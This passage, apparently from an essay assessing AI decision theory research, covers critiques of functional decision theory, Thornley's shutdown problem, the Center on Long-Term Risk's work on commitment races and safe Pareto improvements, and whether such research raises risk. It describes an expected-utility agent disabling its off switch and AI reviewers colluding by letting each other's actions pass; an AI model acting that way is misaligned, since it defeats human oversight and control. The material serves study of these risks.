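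MacAskill's example is a good reason to doubt that FDT describes what people ordinarily mean by a rational act. It is less relevant to AI design, because a designer chooses before anyone has seen a bomb. At that point, the risk of death is far smaller than the risks people routinely accept to save much less than $100, for example by driving across town.

### What counts as the same algorithm

The critics' technical objections are more relevant to a designer. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a mild version in an interview. She said nobody had written up the new theories with the precision and rigour usual in work on CDT and EDT, so it was unclear to her whether any of them was a genuine competitor or just an intriguing idea that might one day lead to one.

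Schwarz identified some of the missing details. If an FDT agent treated its impossible suppositions as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, anything would follow from them. It could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but also that the box would contain a million dollars, or a round square.

He also asked what the agent should assume about its answers to other problems. If imagining a different answer to one problem also changes its answers to others, the agent may choose an act because of the benefits of an unrelated choice. He suggested that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act here", which is possible. Here a specialist gave a new theory the kind of help it needs.

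MacAskill doubted that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning there, but the same algorithm in different notation if people in that country use the sign for positive numbers. An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm, so the agent's choice could depend on an arbitrary interpretation.

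MacAskill described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm and knows only the agent's nationality. Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box. An FDT agent would apparently treat the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thought this removed much of the reason for adopting FDT, since the usual argument for one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works.

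Demski accepted much of this. He called the problem of specifying logical counterfactuals grave, but thought other theories would eventually face it too, because an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove facts about its own actions. He was willing to two-box when the predictor used very weak evidence such as nationality. He also agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined the class of "fair" problems on which they claimed FDT does best.

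FDT did better with reviewers when Soares wrote about it with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents new counterexamples to both EDT and CDT and offers FDT as a solution. In one of them, the best act is causally dominated, meaning that another act would have better consequences whatever the state of the world. The title refers to an old puzzle about a man who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, while Death has predicted where he will go and is waiting there.

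The paper appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, which had once been voted the second-best philosophy journal, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Its publication is evidence against the idea that philosophers excluded FDT because it came from outsiders, though it doesn't mean that the reviewers accepted the theory. Schwarz had mainly blamed the earlier paper's rejection on its lack of clarity and accuracy, and noted that highly ranked journals accept less than 5% of submissions.

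### One question or two

In a November 2019 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant quoted Greaves and asked Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, why academic experts seemed so sceptical. Shlegeris said he understood the criticisms by Schwarz and MacAskill but found them unpersuasive, though he admitted it was tricky to disagree with the most obvious experts. He guessed that Schwarz was right that the earlier paper neglected relevant philosophy, including Gauthier's. He thought academics were less interested in writing down a decision theory that would produce good outcomes if an AI used it.

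Another participant, who was sympathetic to CDT, explained this with a distinction MacAskill had also drawn. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes a decision rational, while a decision procedure is a method for making decisions. In chess, the winner is the player who delivers checkmate, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, someone can accept CDT as the criterion and still build an AI that one-boxes. The participant knew of no supporter of CDT who wanted AI systems that always acted on it, and concluded that AI researchers had little need to settle the academic dispute.

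Bensinger disagreed, arguing that the same standards make a decision good whether a brain or a computer makes it, just as people and calculators use the same arithmetic. He placed MIRI's work in an academic tradition called "success-first" decision theory, which includes Gauthier and Meacham and judges a theory by how well its followers do. He also said that MIRI wasn't very good at talking with philosophers and had too many other priorities to put as much effort into it as he would have liked. On his account, MIRI and some philosophers were working on the same subject, which strengthens the charge of duplication.

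The two came closest to identifying why the academic dispute might matter to a designer when they discussed voting. Bensinger imagined a woman who follows CDT until she is 20 and then adopts the decision rule that CDT recommends adopting. He expected her to coordinate with other voters whose thinking had become like hers after her 20th birthday, but to ignore similarities that came from a shared childhood, because nothing she did at 20 could have caused them. He saw no principled reason for her to treat the two kinds of similarity differently.

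The other participant thought she would ignore both kinds of similarity, because changing only herself wouldn't cause anyone else to vote differently. But this participant became less sure that supporters of different theories would always build the same AI. They would all build an AI that one-boxes, and they would all design twin AIs to cooperate with each other. But they might disagree about whether an AI should cooperate with strangers merely because those strangers reason as it does.

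In August 2021 Bensinger published *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead. Scott Garrabrant, who had developed logical induction, said that most decision theorists hadn't really considered the idea "I am an algorithm" as an alternative to "I am a physical object". He classified theories by whether the agent identifies with its algorithm, whether it compares options using evidence or causal counterfactuals, and whether it is updateless. Demski thought that people who had spent a lot of time on these questions generally agreed that an agent controls the policy of agents sufficiently like it, but still disagreed about counterfactuals and updatelessness.

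Beckstead asked what "sufficiently resemble" means and, for example, how many extra votes a voter should expect her own decision to bring her favourite candidate. Demski said he would look at how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, and then how that correlation changes if she sets aside some of what she knows. He called this adjustment ad hoc and had no rule for which information to set aside. He also asked which starting probabilities an updateless agent should use, and whether realistic agents have any. Two years after MacAskill's critique, MIRI's researchers still had no general answer to a problem he had raised.

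Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that decision theorists describe how an idealised decider chooses because the idealisation helps explain real behaviour. He doesn't think the subject is supposed to help anyone make decisions. People shouldn't imitate the idealised decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because it differs from us. If Weatherson is right, an AI designer can't use an academic decision theory as a specification. But the theory could still help people understand an AI whose behaviour is close to the ideal, which resembles the argument from prediction.

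*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) says that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not how to program an AI. A commenter objected that this was an attempt to win the argument by definition. But the definition strengthens the case for separate funding, because if academic decision theory excludes the programming question, someone else has to study it.

### Philosophers on AI agents since 2023

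Some academics have addressed questions about AI agents directly. Liu, Hartmann and Price wrote a journal editorial titled "Decision theory and the future of AI". *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, proposed decision-theoretic models of individual AI systems and game-theoretic models of how several systems would interact.

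In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran a fellowship for philosophers. CAIS (2023) announced drafts by J. Dmitri Gallow and Simon Goldstein, along with a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. A 2025 issue, according to the Digitale Bibliotheek, includes Goldstein's paper on AI that seeks to be shut down, Bales's paper on exploitation, and Elliott Thornley's "The shutdown problem: an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists".

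Thornley's puzzle is how to build a capable agent that shuts down when people press a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 4 if someone shuts it down, and can disable the button at a cost of 1. If the chance that someone will press the button is 50%, leaving it alone is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

Disabling the off switch is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that maximises expected utility disables it. In a manuscript listed in PhilArchive's *artificial intelligence safety* collection, Thornley proposes incomplete preferences as a solution. Orthodox decision theory assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's agent has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, and a small bonus for one of them doesn't create a preference. Thornley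 hopes that such an agent won't give anything up to keep itself running. This is a question about what to build, and Thornley approaches it with the field's standard tools.

Gallow examined instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as power. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, he showed that some traditional arguments for this claim may fail in orthodox decision theory, at least if we know nothing about the AI's goals. They add that researchers are still investigating this. Academic decision theory can therefore help test the arguments that AI is dangerous without FDT.

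Goldstein describes a growing group of academic philosophers working on AI safety and calls decision theory a persistent theme in their work, though they also work on other parts of the field. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review areas where philosophers can contribute, including supervising systems more capable than their designers and understanding what happens inside machine-learning models. An AI safety organisation paid for the CAIS fellowship, so it isn't evidence that universities would have done all this without outside money.

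Thornley, Gallow and Bales mainly study an agent's preferences and what follows from them. The questions that FDT's critics exposed are different:

- What should an agent assume would follow if its program gave a different output?
- How similar must another program be before the agent should reason as if it were choosing for both?
- How should an agent with limited computing power choose a policy for situations it hasn't thought of?

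These gaps cover only part of decision theory. Another defence of one-boxing, or another general argument for judging dispositions instead of acts, would mostly duplicate academic work. A funder who wants answers to the remaining questions could pay philosophers to work on them with computer scientists, and would benefit from the philosophers' knowledge of earlier mistakes. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem supporting CDT to FDT. Schwarz pointed out that the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay consistent when the agent supposes that it will act differently, and that FDT's impossible suppositions seem to make them inconsistent.

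## The Center on Long-Term Risk's case: conflict and suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a UK charity that studies how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It came to decision theory because it worried about what several powerful agents might do to one another, whereas MIRI's researchers mostly asked how one powerful agent should reason.

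An AI indifferent to people might kill them, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer. Someone who wants a concession from an AI that cares about people does have a reason, because they can threaten to hurt people and may carry out the threat if the AI refuses. Getting each AI to serve its owner doesn't remove this danger, since the AIs can still threaten or fight one another on behalf of owners who disagree. It might even make things worse by letting others pressure an AI through threats to its owner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, wrote that if an AI with good values ended up fighting other value systems, people would wish they had built one that cared only about paperclips.

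### Cooperation between distant agents

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which started publishing on reducing suffering before it did much work on decision theory. CLR's *Research* lists a 2013 essay arguing that agents with different values often do better by compromising than by fighting, and that a future without compromise could be many times worse than one with it.

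Decision theory became central when FRI's researchers asked whether agents could compromise without ever meeting. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, started from the argument for cooperating with a copy of oneself, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. A large enough universe probably contains many civilisations that reason somewhat as we do. If we take their values into account, we get evidence that some of them take ours into account, even though no signal could ever pass between us.

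One of Hofstadter's games shows why the size of the universe matters. Twenty people each send in a letter without communicating. A player who writes C gives every other player $2, and a player who writes D gives herself $5. If everyone writes C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if everyone writes D, each gets $5. Under CDT a player writes D, because her letter can't change anyone else's. Under EDT she also asks how much more likely each of the others is to write C if she does. Call this difference k. Writing C costs her $5 and is evidence of an extra $38 × k, so it is worthwhile if

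k > 5 ÷ 38 ≈ 13%

With 2,000 other players instead of 19, k only has to exceed 5 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.1%. So even a very weak resemblance to other agents could be enough if there were very many of them.

Oesterheld concluded that people should promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and make sure that their more intelligent descendants cooperate in this way. People could accept most of this advice without believing in correlated choices, so the theory changes less about what to do now than its ambition suggests. A 2024 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list also questions whether the idea should guide humans or early AI systems. Its author expects agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, an agent's choice is evidence mainly about agents who already want the same things, and it has little to gain by trading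 with the rest. The center's *Overview* of this research describes it as "not currently one of our research priorities".

### Why rational agents might fight

CLR makes its case mainly in a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Jesse Clifton, who later directed CLR, wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

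Such systems might never fight, since war destroys things that both sides could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might go to war anyway. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

Clifton set aside the third reason using an argument by another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries both value a territory at 100, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. This is worth 60 on average to the first country and 40 to the second, so each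 gains 20 by not fighting.

That leaves trust and private information, and AI could change both. AI systems may be able to inspect one another's code, predict one another's behavior, and commit to a promise by modifying themselves or building successors that will keep it. These abilities would make both peace agreements and threats more credible.

The agenda draws on several fields, with different questions for each. These are some of them:

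| Field | What Clifton wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Game theory | How can programs cooperate if they see only part of each other's code? How can two sides settle if they disagree about who would win a war? |
| Machine learning | Will AIs that developers train together learn to punish offers they consider unfair? Does ordinary adversarial testing reveal a tendency to make destructive threats? |
| Decision theory | Which decision theory does a training method produce? How should an agent with limited computing power treat other agents' choices that correlate with its own? |

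The agenda's game theory questions continue the work on programs like FairBot, which cooperate by reading each other's code. Decision theory has a smaller place, with a short discussion under machine learning and part of the last of seven sections.

Researchers have made some progress on the first of the decision-theoretic questions. A 2018 note in CLR's list proves that an agent will follow EDT if it does whatever has earned high rewards in similar past problems. For instance, if a predictor has forecast each of its choices correctly, the agent remembers finding the million whenever it took one box, so it takes one box again.

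But Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse showed in 2021 that a common kind of reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each act, can behave quite differently in environments that respond to its policy. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box according to how often the learner takes only that box. Whatever that frequency is, the learner finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on average, so it can't settle on taking only the opaque one. An AI's decision theory may depend on details of training that its developers never thought of as affecting its decision theory. This is a useful reply to critics who say that nobody writes a decision theory into a trained system, though it doesn't show that the difference will matter outside such problems.

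### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's post, which CLR lists among its research, describes how the ability to make binding promises could lead to disaster. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before the other does. In the following game, which uses invented payoffs, two AIs, A and B, are dividing a resource, and each can either compromise or demand most of it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

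| | B compromises | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| A compromises | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A demands | 8, 2 | −10, −10 |

If A has irrevocably committed to demanding and B knows it, B can choose only between getting 2 and getting −10, so B gives way and A gets 8. B would like to do the same to A, so each wants to commit early, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches.

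The danger comes from any delay between one AI committing itself and the other finding out. Suppose A must decide without knowing whether B has already bound itself, and puts the chance that it has at q. If B hasn't, it will give way to a demand and match a compromise. Binding itself is worth 8(1 − q) − 10q to A, and compromising is worth 5(1 − q) + 2q. Binding is worth more whenever q is less than 20%. If each AI puts the chance at 10%, both will bind themselves and get −10.

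An AI might try to avoid this by promising to withdraw its demand if the other side turns out to have made one too. In a 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that a rival that knows about this escape clause can exploit it by making a high demand and waiting for the AI to back down. The AI may therefore prefer a commitment without the clause.

Kokotajlo thought that even careful AIs could end up in conflict. Two of them might think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair split, but they can give different answers. When the AIs meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

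Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents who foresee this may not think longer before committing themselves. All of them would benefit if everyone waited, but each benefits from going first, so they may bind themselves while they still know too little to do it well. He was not reassured that people seldom carry out devastating threats, because people can't edit their own minds to make themselves keep a promise, and most have to worry about their reputation. He was not certain that the problem was serious, but thought the stakes justified much more work on it.

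Kokotajlo compared adopting an updateless decision theory to making a great many commitments at once. By his argument, an AI could enter a commitment race just by changing its decision theory, and MIRI's advice that agents should be updateless is risky if agents follow it before they understand which policies are good.

### A safe Pareto improvement

CLR's main proposal for limiting the damage started with surrogate goals, which Oesterheld suggested in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann described publicly in 2017. An agent that expects threats adopts an extra goal it doesn't really care about, hoping that others will threaten that goal instead.

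In Clifton's version, carrying out a threat against the target's real goal leaves the target 10 worse off and the threatener 2 worse off. Carrying out a threat against the surrogate leaves the threatener only 1.9 worse off, and the target gives in to such a threat exactly as often as to one against its real goal. The threatener therefore slightly prefers to threaten the surrogate. If the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead, the target loses nothing it values. The threatener has to believe that the target will treat the surrogate as if it mattered, which may be hard to demonstrate.

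Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalized the idea into the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). This is a change to how delegates bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining goes.

In the demand game, suppose A and B are the owners and have appointed AI delegates to bargain for them. Before the bargaining starts, the owners agree that a clash of demands will lead to a harmless substitute for conflict, such as a simulated war after which neither side gets anything. This pays each owner 0 instead of −10. They also instruct the delegates to bargain as if the substitute were as bad as a real war. The delegates face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs, so they should make the same demands as before. If both would have demanded 20% of the time, each owner gains

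0.20 × (0 − (−10)) = 2

on average. Nothing else changes.

The owners don't need to know that clashes happen 20% of the time. If the rate were 1%, each would gain 0.1, and if it were zero, nobody would lose. The 2025 paper *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* illustrates why this is unusual. It describes someone who can let Alice and Bob either play Chicken or take $5 each. Whether Chicken is better for them depends on how they would play it, and game theory often doesn't settle that. With an SPI, the comparison doesn't require predicting how they would play. The parties also don't have to agree on what a fair division is, which is where the AIs in Kokotajlo's story went wrong.

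The argument depends heavily on an assumption about the delegates. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states one version, that delegates will play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure and neither contains an act that is always worse than another. This is plausible for a program that responds only to the payoffs in its instructions, but less so for one that understands why its owner gave it those instructions.

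### Why demands must not rise

The improvement disappears if the delegates, or the owners who instruct them, become more aggressive because conflict does less harm. Suppose the delegates take the true payoff of 0 into account. Demanding is now worth 8(1 − q), where q is the chance that the other side demands, while compromising is still worth 5(1 − q) + 2q. Demanding is therefore the better choice whenever q is below 60%, compared with 20% before. If both sides demand exactly 60% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. The table shows the resulting averages.

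| | How often each side demands | How often they clash | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 20% | 4% | 4.4 |
| Harmless substitute, same demands | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| Harmless substitute, higher demands | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |

Higher demands leave both sides worse off than when conflict was real, even though no clash hurts anyone. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, as when insured drivers take less care.

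The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects each party to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other to demand more. It has considered two ways to make this condition precise. Under the first, an agent's demands may not depend on whether its counterpart takes part. The second is stricter and also rules out raising demands beforehand because the agent believes its counterpart will take part. For example, an owner who knows that an AI with a surrogate goal will handle her negotiations in 20 years might spend those years making reckless commitments, and the AI's restraint would come too late. So surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

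Even when an SPI would benefit everyone, each party must still be willing to adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examined programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate if their demands would otherwise clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each prefers to use such a program. Each is also guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the demand game, that payoff is 2, which a player gets by giving way, so the players avoid −10 but aren't guaranteed 5. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this.

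CLR wants to test or relax several assumptions behind the result, for example by asking what happens when one side moves first. Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the original argument. An SPI may be better than the instructions owners would have given by default, but an owner could reject both and choose a third set. In the demand game, for instance, she might tell her delegate to always demand.

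### What CLR works on now

CLR has two current research agendas. One is about "model personas", bundles of traits such as spitefulness or sadism that language models may pick up in training. The other is the SPI agenda of April 2026, in which CLR wants to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, work out which early decisions by AI developers could also rule them out, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. Little of the SPI agenda is about finding better bargaining rules.

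Decision theory accounts for a small and shrinking share of CLR's output. Of the 139 items on CLR's list, which goes back to 2009, 13 (about 9%) have the tag "Decision theory". None of the 14 items from 2026 has it, while nine concern personas and five concern SPIs. The older page *Priority areas* had a separate heading for decision theory and formal epistemology, but CLR now calls that page outdated. The tags understate the subject's influence somewhat, since SPIs grew out of the same questions about prediction and commitment.

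Few people work even on SPIs. In its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR reported that "very limited capacity" was holding up progress. Of the eight fellows it hosted that summer, six worked on personas and one on SPIs. CLR ran a four-week online course in August to find more people, and planned to hire for the agenda.

In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget, to pay for one to three empirical researchers, one researcher to study when to intervene, a community coordinator and computing. In an earlier appeal, it had set a minimum of $750,000 and reported a funding shortfall.

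The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. Along with the Foresight Institute, it supported CLR's experiments on whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general. Some of this research also takes place at Carnegie Mellon University, where Conitzer leads a laboratory for cooperative AI. Papers on SPIs have continued to appear, including *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). A donor who cares about conflict between AIs can therefore support work on it without funding decision theory separately.

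### Is game theory enough?

Most of CLR's case uses game theory. The calculations for the demand game require only payoffs, probabilities and the ability to make commitments. An owner can also accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) without an opinion on Newcomb's problem. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the danger of conflict justifies funding bargaining theory but not decision theory.

But the choice of decision theory can change the outcome of the game. Suppose A and B are identical programs and know it. Under EDT or FDT they compromise, just as they would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy. Under CDT, if each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will make a demand, both make demands. Standard game theory treats the players' choices as independent, so it leaves out this effect unless the analyst adds the correlation. The example is less helpful for AIs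 from rival developers, which may not be similar enough for the same reasoning to apply.

CLR's researchers also disagree with the way MIRI usually compared decision theories. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in "Winning isn't enough", a 2024 post on CLR's list, that choosing whichever theory wins gives very little guidance, because people need further assumptions to define winning. If they are right, developers won't learn how an AI should bargain from a demonstration that FDT agents get rich in Newcomb's problem.

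The objection is largely right about CLR's present work. In its SPI agenda, CLR asks how an AI's attitudes to decision theory would affect its willingness to use SPIs. It lists this among questions that seem important but less tractable or urgent than the rest, and hopes to give them to AI research assistants later.

### Would capable AIs find these solutions themselves?

If SPIs benefit everyone, AIs clever enough to fight a catastrophic war should be clever enough to discover them. CLR agrees that AIs will probably use SPIs by default, which limits how much the research can achieve. If AIs would use SPIs anyway in 90% of the cases where SPIs could prevent a disaster, even perfect research could improve only the other 10%.

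CLR replies that AIs or people may close off the option before anyone has thought about it properly. For example, developers might reasonably forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. It also says that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

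This is a better answer than Yudkowsky's general doubt that AI could solve philosophical problems for its makers, because it identifies particular decisions that might be irreversible. It supports a fairly small programme to find those decisions and warn developers about them, which doesn't require a finished theory of rational choice. CLR also acknowledges that its interventions could backfire, for example by delaying commitments that would have supported SPIs. Clifton had already acknowledged that better theories of commitment might make threats more effective.

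### Does the case depend on giving suffering special weight?

Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters far more than anything else has a clear reason to study conflict between AIs. Others may think that an AI indifferent to people is a more likely danger and easier to address through technical research.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe from an indifferent AI is 10% and the chance of one from conflict between AIs is 0.5%. If both problems had the same number of researchers and were equally tractable, work on conflict would be the better choice only if its catastrophe were more than 20 times as bad. Someone who thinks conflict could cause astronomical suffering might easily accept that, while someone who mainly wants humanity to survive might not. But if conflict had only a twentieth as many researchers, the two would be equally good choices even if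 the catastrophes were equally bad.

A funder therefore doesn't have to share CLR's ethics to support some of its work, especially since a destructive war between AIs would be terrible on almost any view. The argument is weaker for research that matters mainly through very distant or speculative effects, such as cooperation with other civilisations. The argument also supports work on conflict as a whole, and most of CLR's work on conflict is now on language models and bargaining.

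## Whether decision theory research could increase risk

Some decision theory researchers worried that their work might make AI more dangerous, while critics mostly thought it would waste money. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), wrote in about 2012 that he had become concerned about the dangers of the subject but was having trouble getting even himself to stop working on it.

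Decision theory research could do harm in several different ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It might help people build powerful AI before anyone can control it, or help AI systems cooperate against people. It might also encourage threats, give a small team false confidence, or influence language models trained on it.

### Faster progress towards advanced AI

An account of how an agent should reason could be useful to anyone who wants to build a powerful agent, whether or not they care about safety. In a LessWrong discussion, Dai gave two reasons why the Singularity Institute couldn't just do the safe parts of its research in public. It is hard to tell in advance which problems are safe, and hard to stop a line of research once it has momentum. The problems also lead into one another. Yudkowsky had proposed giving an AI the goals that people would have if they knew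 more and had thought for longer. Working out what that means requires understanding preference, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty. Even if the first researchers were careful, others would join as results appeared, and some might publish dangerous findings to gain an academic reputation.

One participant said that he and Yudkowsky agreed with all this, and that Yudkowsky seemed set on a small closed team. Dai found this confusing, because the institute was already supporting associates who could publish openly. He asked why nobody had mentioned the danger when people discussed whether to publish papers on UDT.

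Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, defended open research. He accepted that it might raise the risk of an unfriendly AI within any given number of years, but he thought early research raised the chance that people would eventually build a Friendly one from roughly 3% to 5%.

Dai thought Nesov was paying too little attention to other ways of succeeding. People might do better to wait for whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), or for a way to make researchers more intelligent, before trying. If open research helped someone build an unfriendly AI first, nobody could make that later attempt. Nesov replied that the later attempt also had only a tiny chance of success.

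To see why this mattered so much, suppose open research adds 1 percentage point to the chance of building a Friendly AI directly but lowers the chance that people get to make the later attempt by 5 points.

| Chance that the later attempt would succeed | Loss from making it less often | Net effect of open research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 20% | 1 point | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | −1.5 points |

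Nesov suggested starting in the open and becoming secretive later. He thought an open project would develop the theory faster and attract talented young mathematicians, whom a closed project could then recruit. He saw no need for secrecy yet because there was hardly any theory. Dai answered that if research is hard to stop, people have to stop encouraging it well before the closed project begins. He would have based the date mainly on the size of the open research community and the institute's influence over it. He still agreed to attend a MIRI workshop, saying he was curious where the participants would take decision theory.

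The subject came up again in the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a 2013 post by Dai. A commenter proposed comparing how much a project speeds up serious safety work with how much it speeds up AI. Suppose safety work would begin in 10 years and advanced AI would arrive in 20. A project that brings the safety work forward by two years and AI by one gives people 11 years to prepare instead of 10. The commenter tentatively favoured projects with this two-to-one ratio, and thought ten to one would be a clear win. Dai doubted that extra years of early work would help much. He expected AI to advance in spurts, with each new design needing new safety methods, and less cautious developers not waiting for them.

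In 2018 MIRI decided not to publish its research by default. In "Pragmatism and Pessimization", the August 2026 part of *What just happened*, Ngo attributes the policy to MIRI's concern that its work could advance AI capabilities. He praises MIRI for putting this concern ahead of its prestige. MIRI still considered some decision theory safe enough to share, since it released *Embedded Agency* the same year and Soares's paper with Levinstein appeared in a philosophy journal in 2020.

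When a group keeps its work secret, it is hard for donors to tell whether it has dangerous results or no results. Jan Kulveit described a similar difficulty in the comments on Ngo's post. In early 2023, his research group in Prague discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them somewhere to write down intermediate steps. The group didn't publish these ideas and continued its theoretical work. It got almost no credit for this, and for some years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

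It is also unclear how much time people gain by keeping an idea private. Ngo mentions a researcher known as Janus, who knew more than a year before most of the field that language models reason better if they write out their steps, but didn't publicise it widely. A commenter who had urged another group to keep quiet about the same technique wasn't sure that this had made any difference or that he would do it again.

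No developer is known to have used MIRI's decision theory to build a more capable AI system, partly because the work has had little practical use. If Shah was right that it has little to do with trained networks, it can't have sped up their development much. Supporters who expect it to transform people's understanding of AI have more reason to worry, because that understanding would also help developers who ignore safety.

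### Cooperation among AI systems

Identical programs that know they will make the same choice can cooperate without communicating. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes AI systems will cooperate with one another, but these systems could do so at the expense of the people supposed to supervise them.

A safeguard that uses one AI to check another is weaker if both AIs tend to fail on the same actions. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they are copies that always reach the same decision, both will miss the same 10%. Copies could fail together because they have the same blind spots, or because each chooses to let the other's actions pass.

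Ngo raised the possibility in a discussion with Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. Ngo compared developers to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and could keep control only while the people he ruled stayed divided. He guessed that Anthropic's practice of giving its Claude models a strong, shared character would help them cooperate with one another more reliably than other models do, which would make their failures more extreme and harder to detect. He didn't cite any experiment that tested this.

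Two AI systems that want the same outcome will cooperate if they can see how to, even if both use CDT. Reasoning about copies makes the most difference when each system cares mainly about its own results, or when they can't communicate. Developers can also use the research to identify when two systems are likely to act alike, and avoid relying on one to supervise the other.

### Threats and commitments

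Publishing research on commitment races could encourage people or AI systems to start one. If they learn that an early commitment can force a rival to give way, they have a reason to commit early.

It isn't obvious whether this research would raise or lower the risk. In the demand game between two AIs, an AI should bind itself only if the chance that its rival has already done so is below 20%. An AI that learns about commitments and thinks its rival hasn't heard of them may put that chance at 5%, in which case binding itself is worth 7.1 and compromising 4.85. But if the research is common knowledge and the AI puts the chance at 30%, binding itself is worth 2.6 and compromising 4.1. Shared knowledge of the danger could therefore make agents more careful.

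An early case of people fearing this kind of information occurred on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. The AI couldn't change what they had done, but people who expected the punishment might help to avoid it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea on the site for several years. It became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

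The argument that a future AI would punish people who did not help create it is weak. Once the AI exists, punishing them uses resources and gains it nothing. It would have a reason to adopt such a policy only if people's decisions depended on an accurate prediction of what it would do, and nobody can predict a superintelligence in that much detail. The AI also has no reason to threaten people who would ignore the threat, which is why an FDT agent refuses to pay the blackmailer in Schwarz's example. Someone worried about every imaginable AI would also have to consider one that punishes people for helping to create its rival.

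Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He had worried that someone might find a similar one that worked, and he thought people shouldn't spread ideas that might harm their readers. But the ban made the idea much better known, and many outsiders took it as evidence that he believed the argument.

This is the only episode in which public discussion of decision theory itself seems to have done some harm, since the idea distressed some readers. The harm came from a bad argument and a badly judged attempt to suppress it. No AI is known to have made a threat or entered a commitment race because of published research.

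### False confidence in a partial theory

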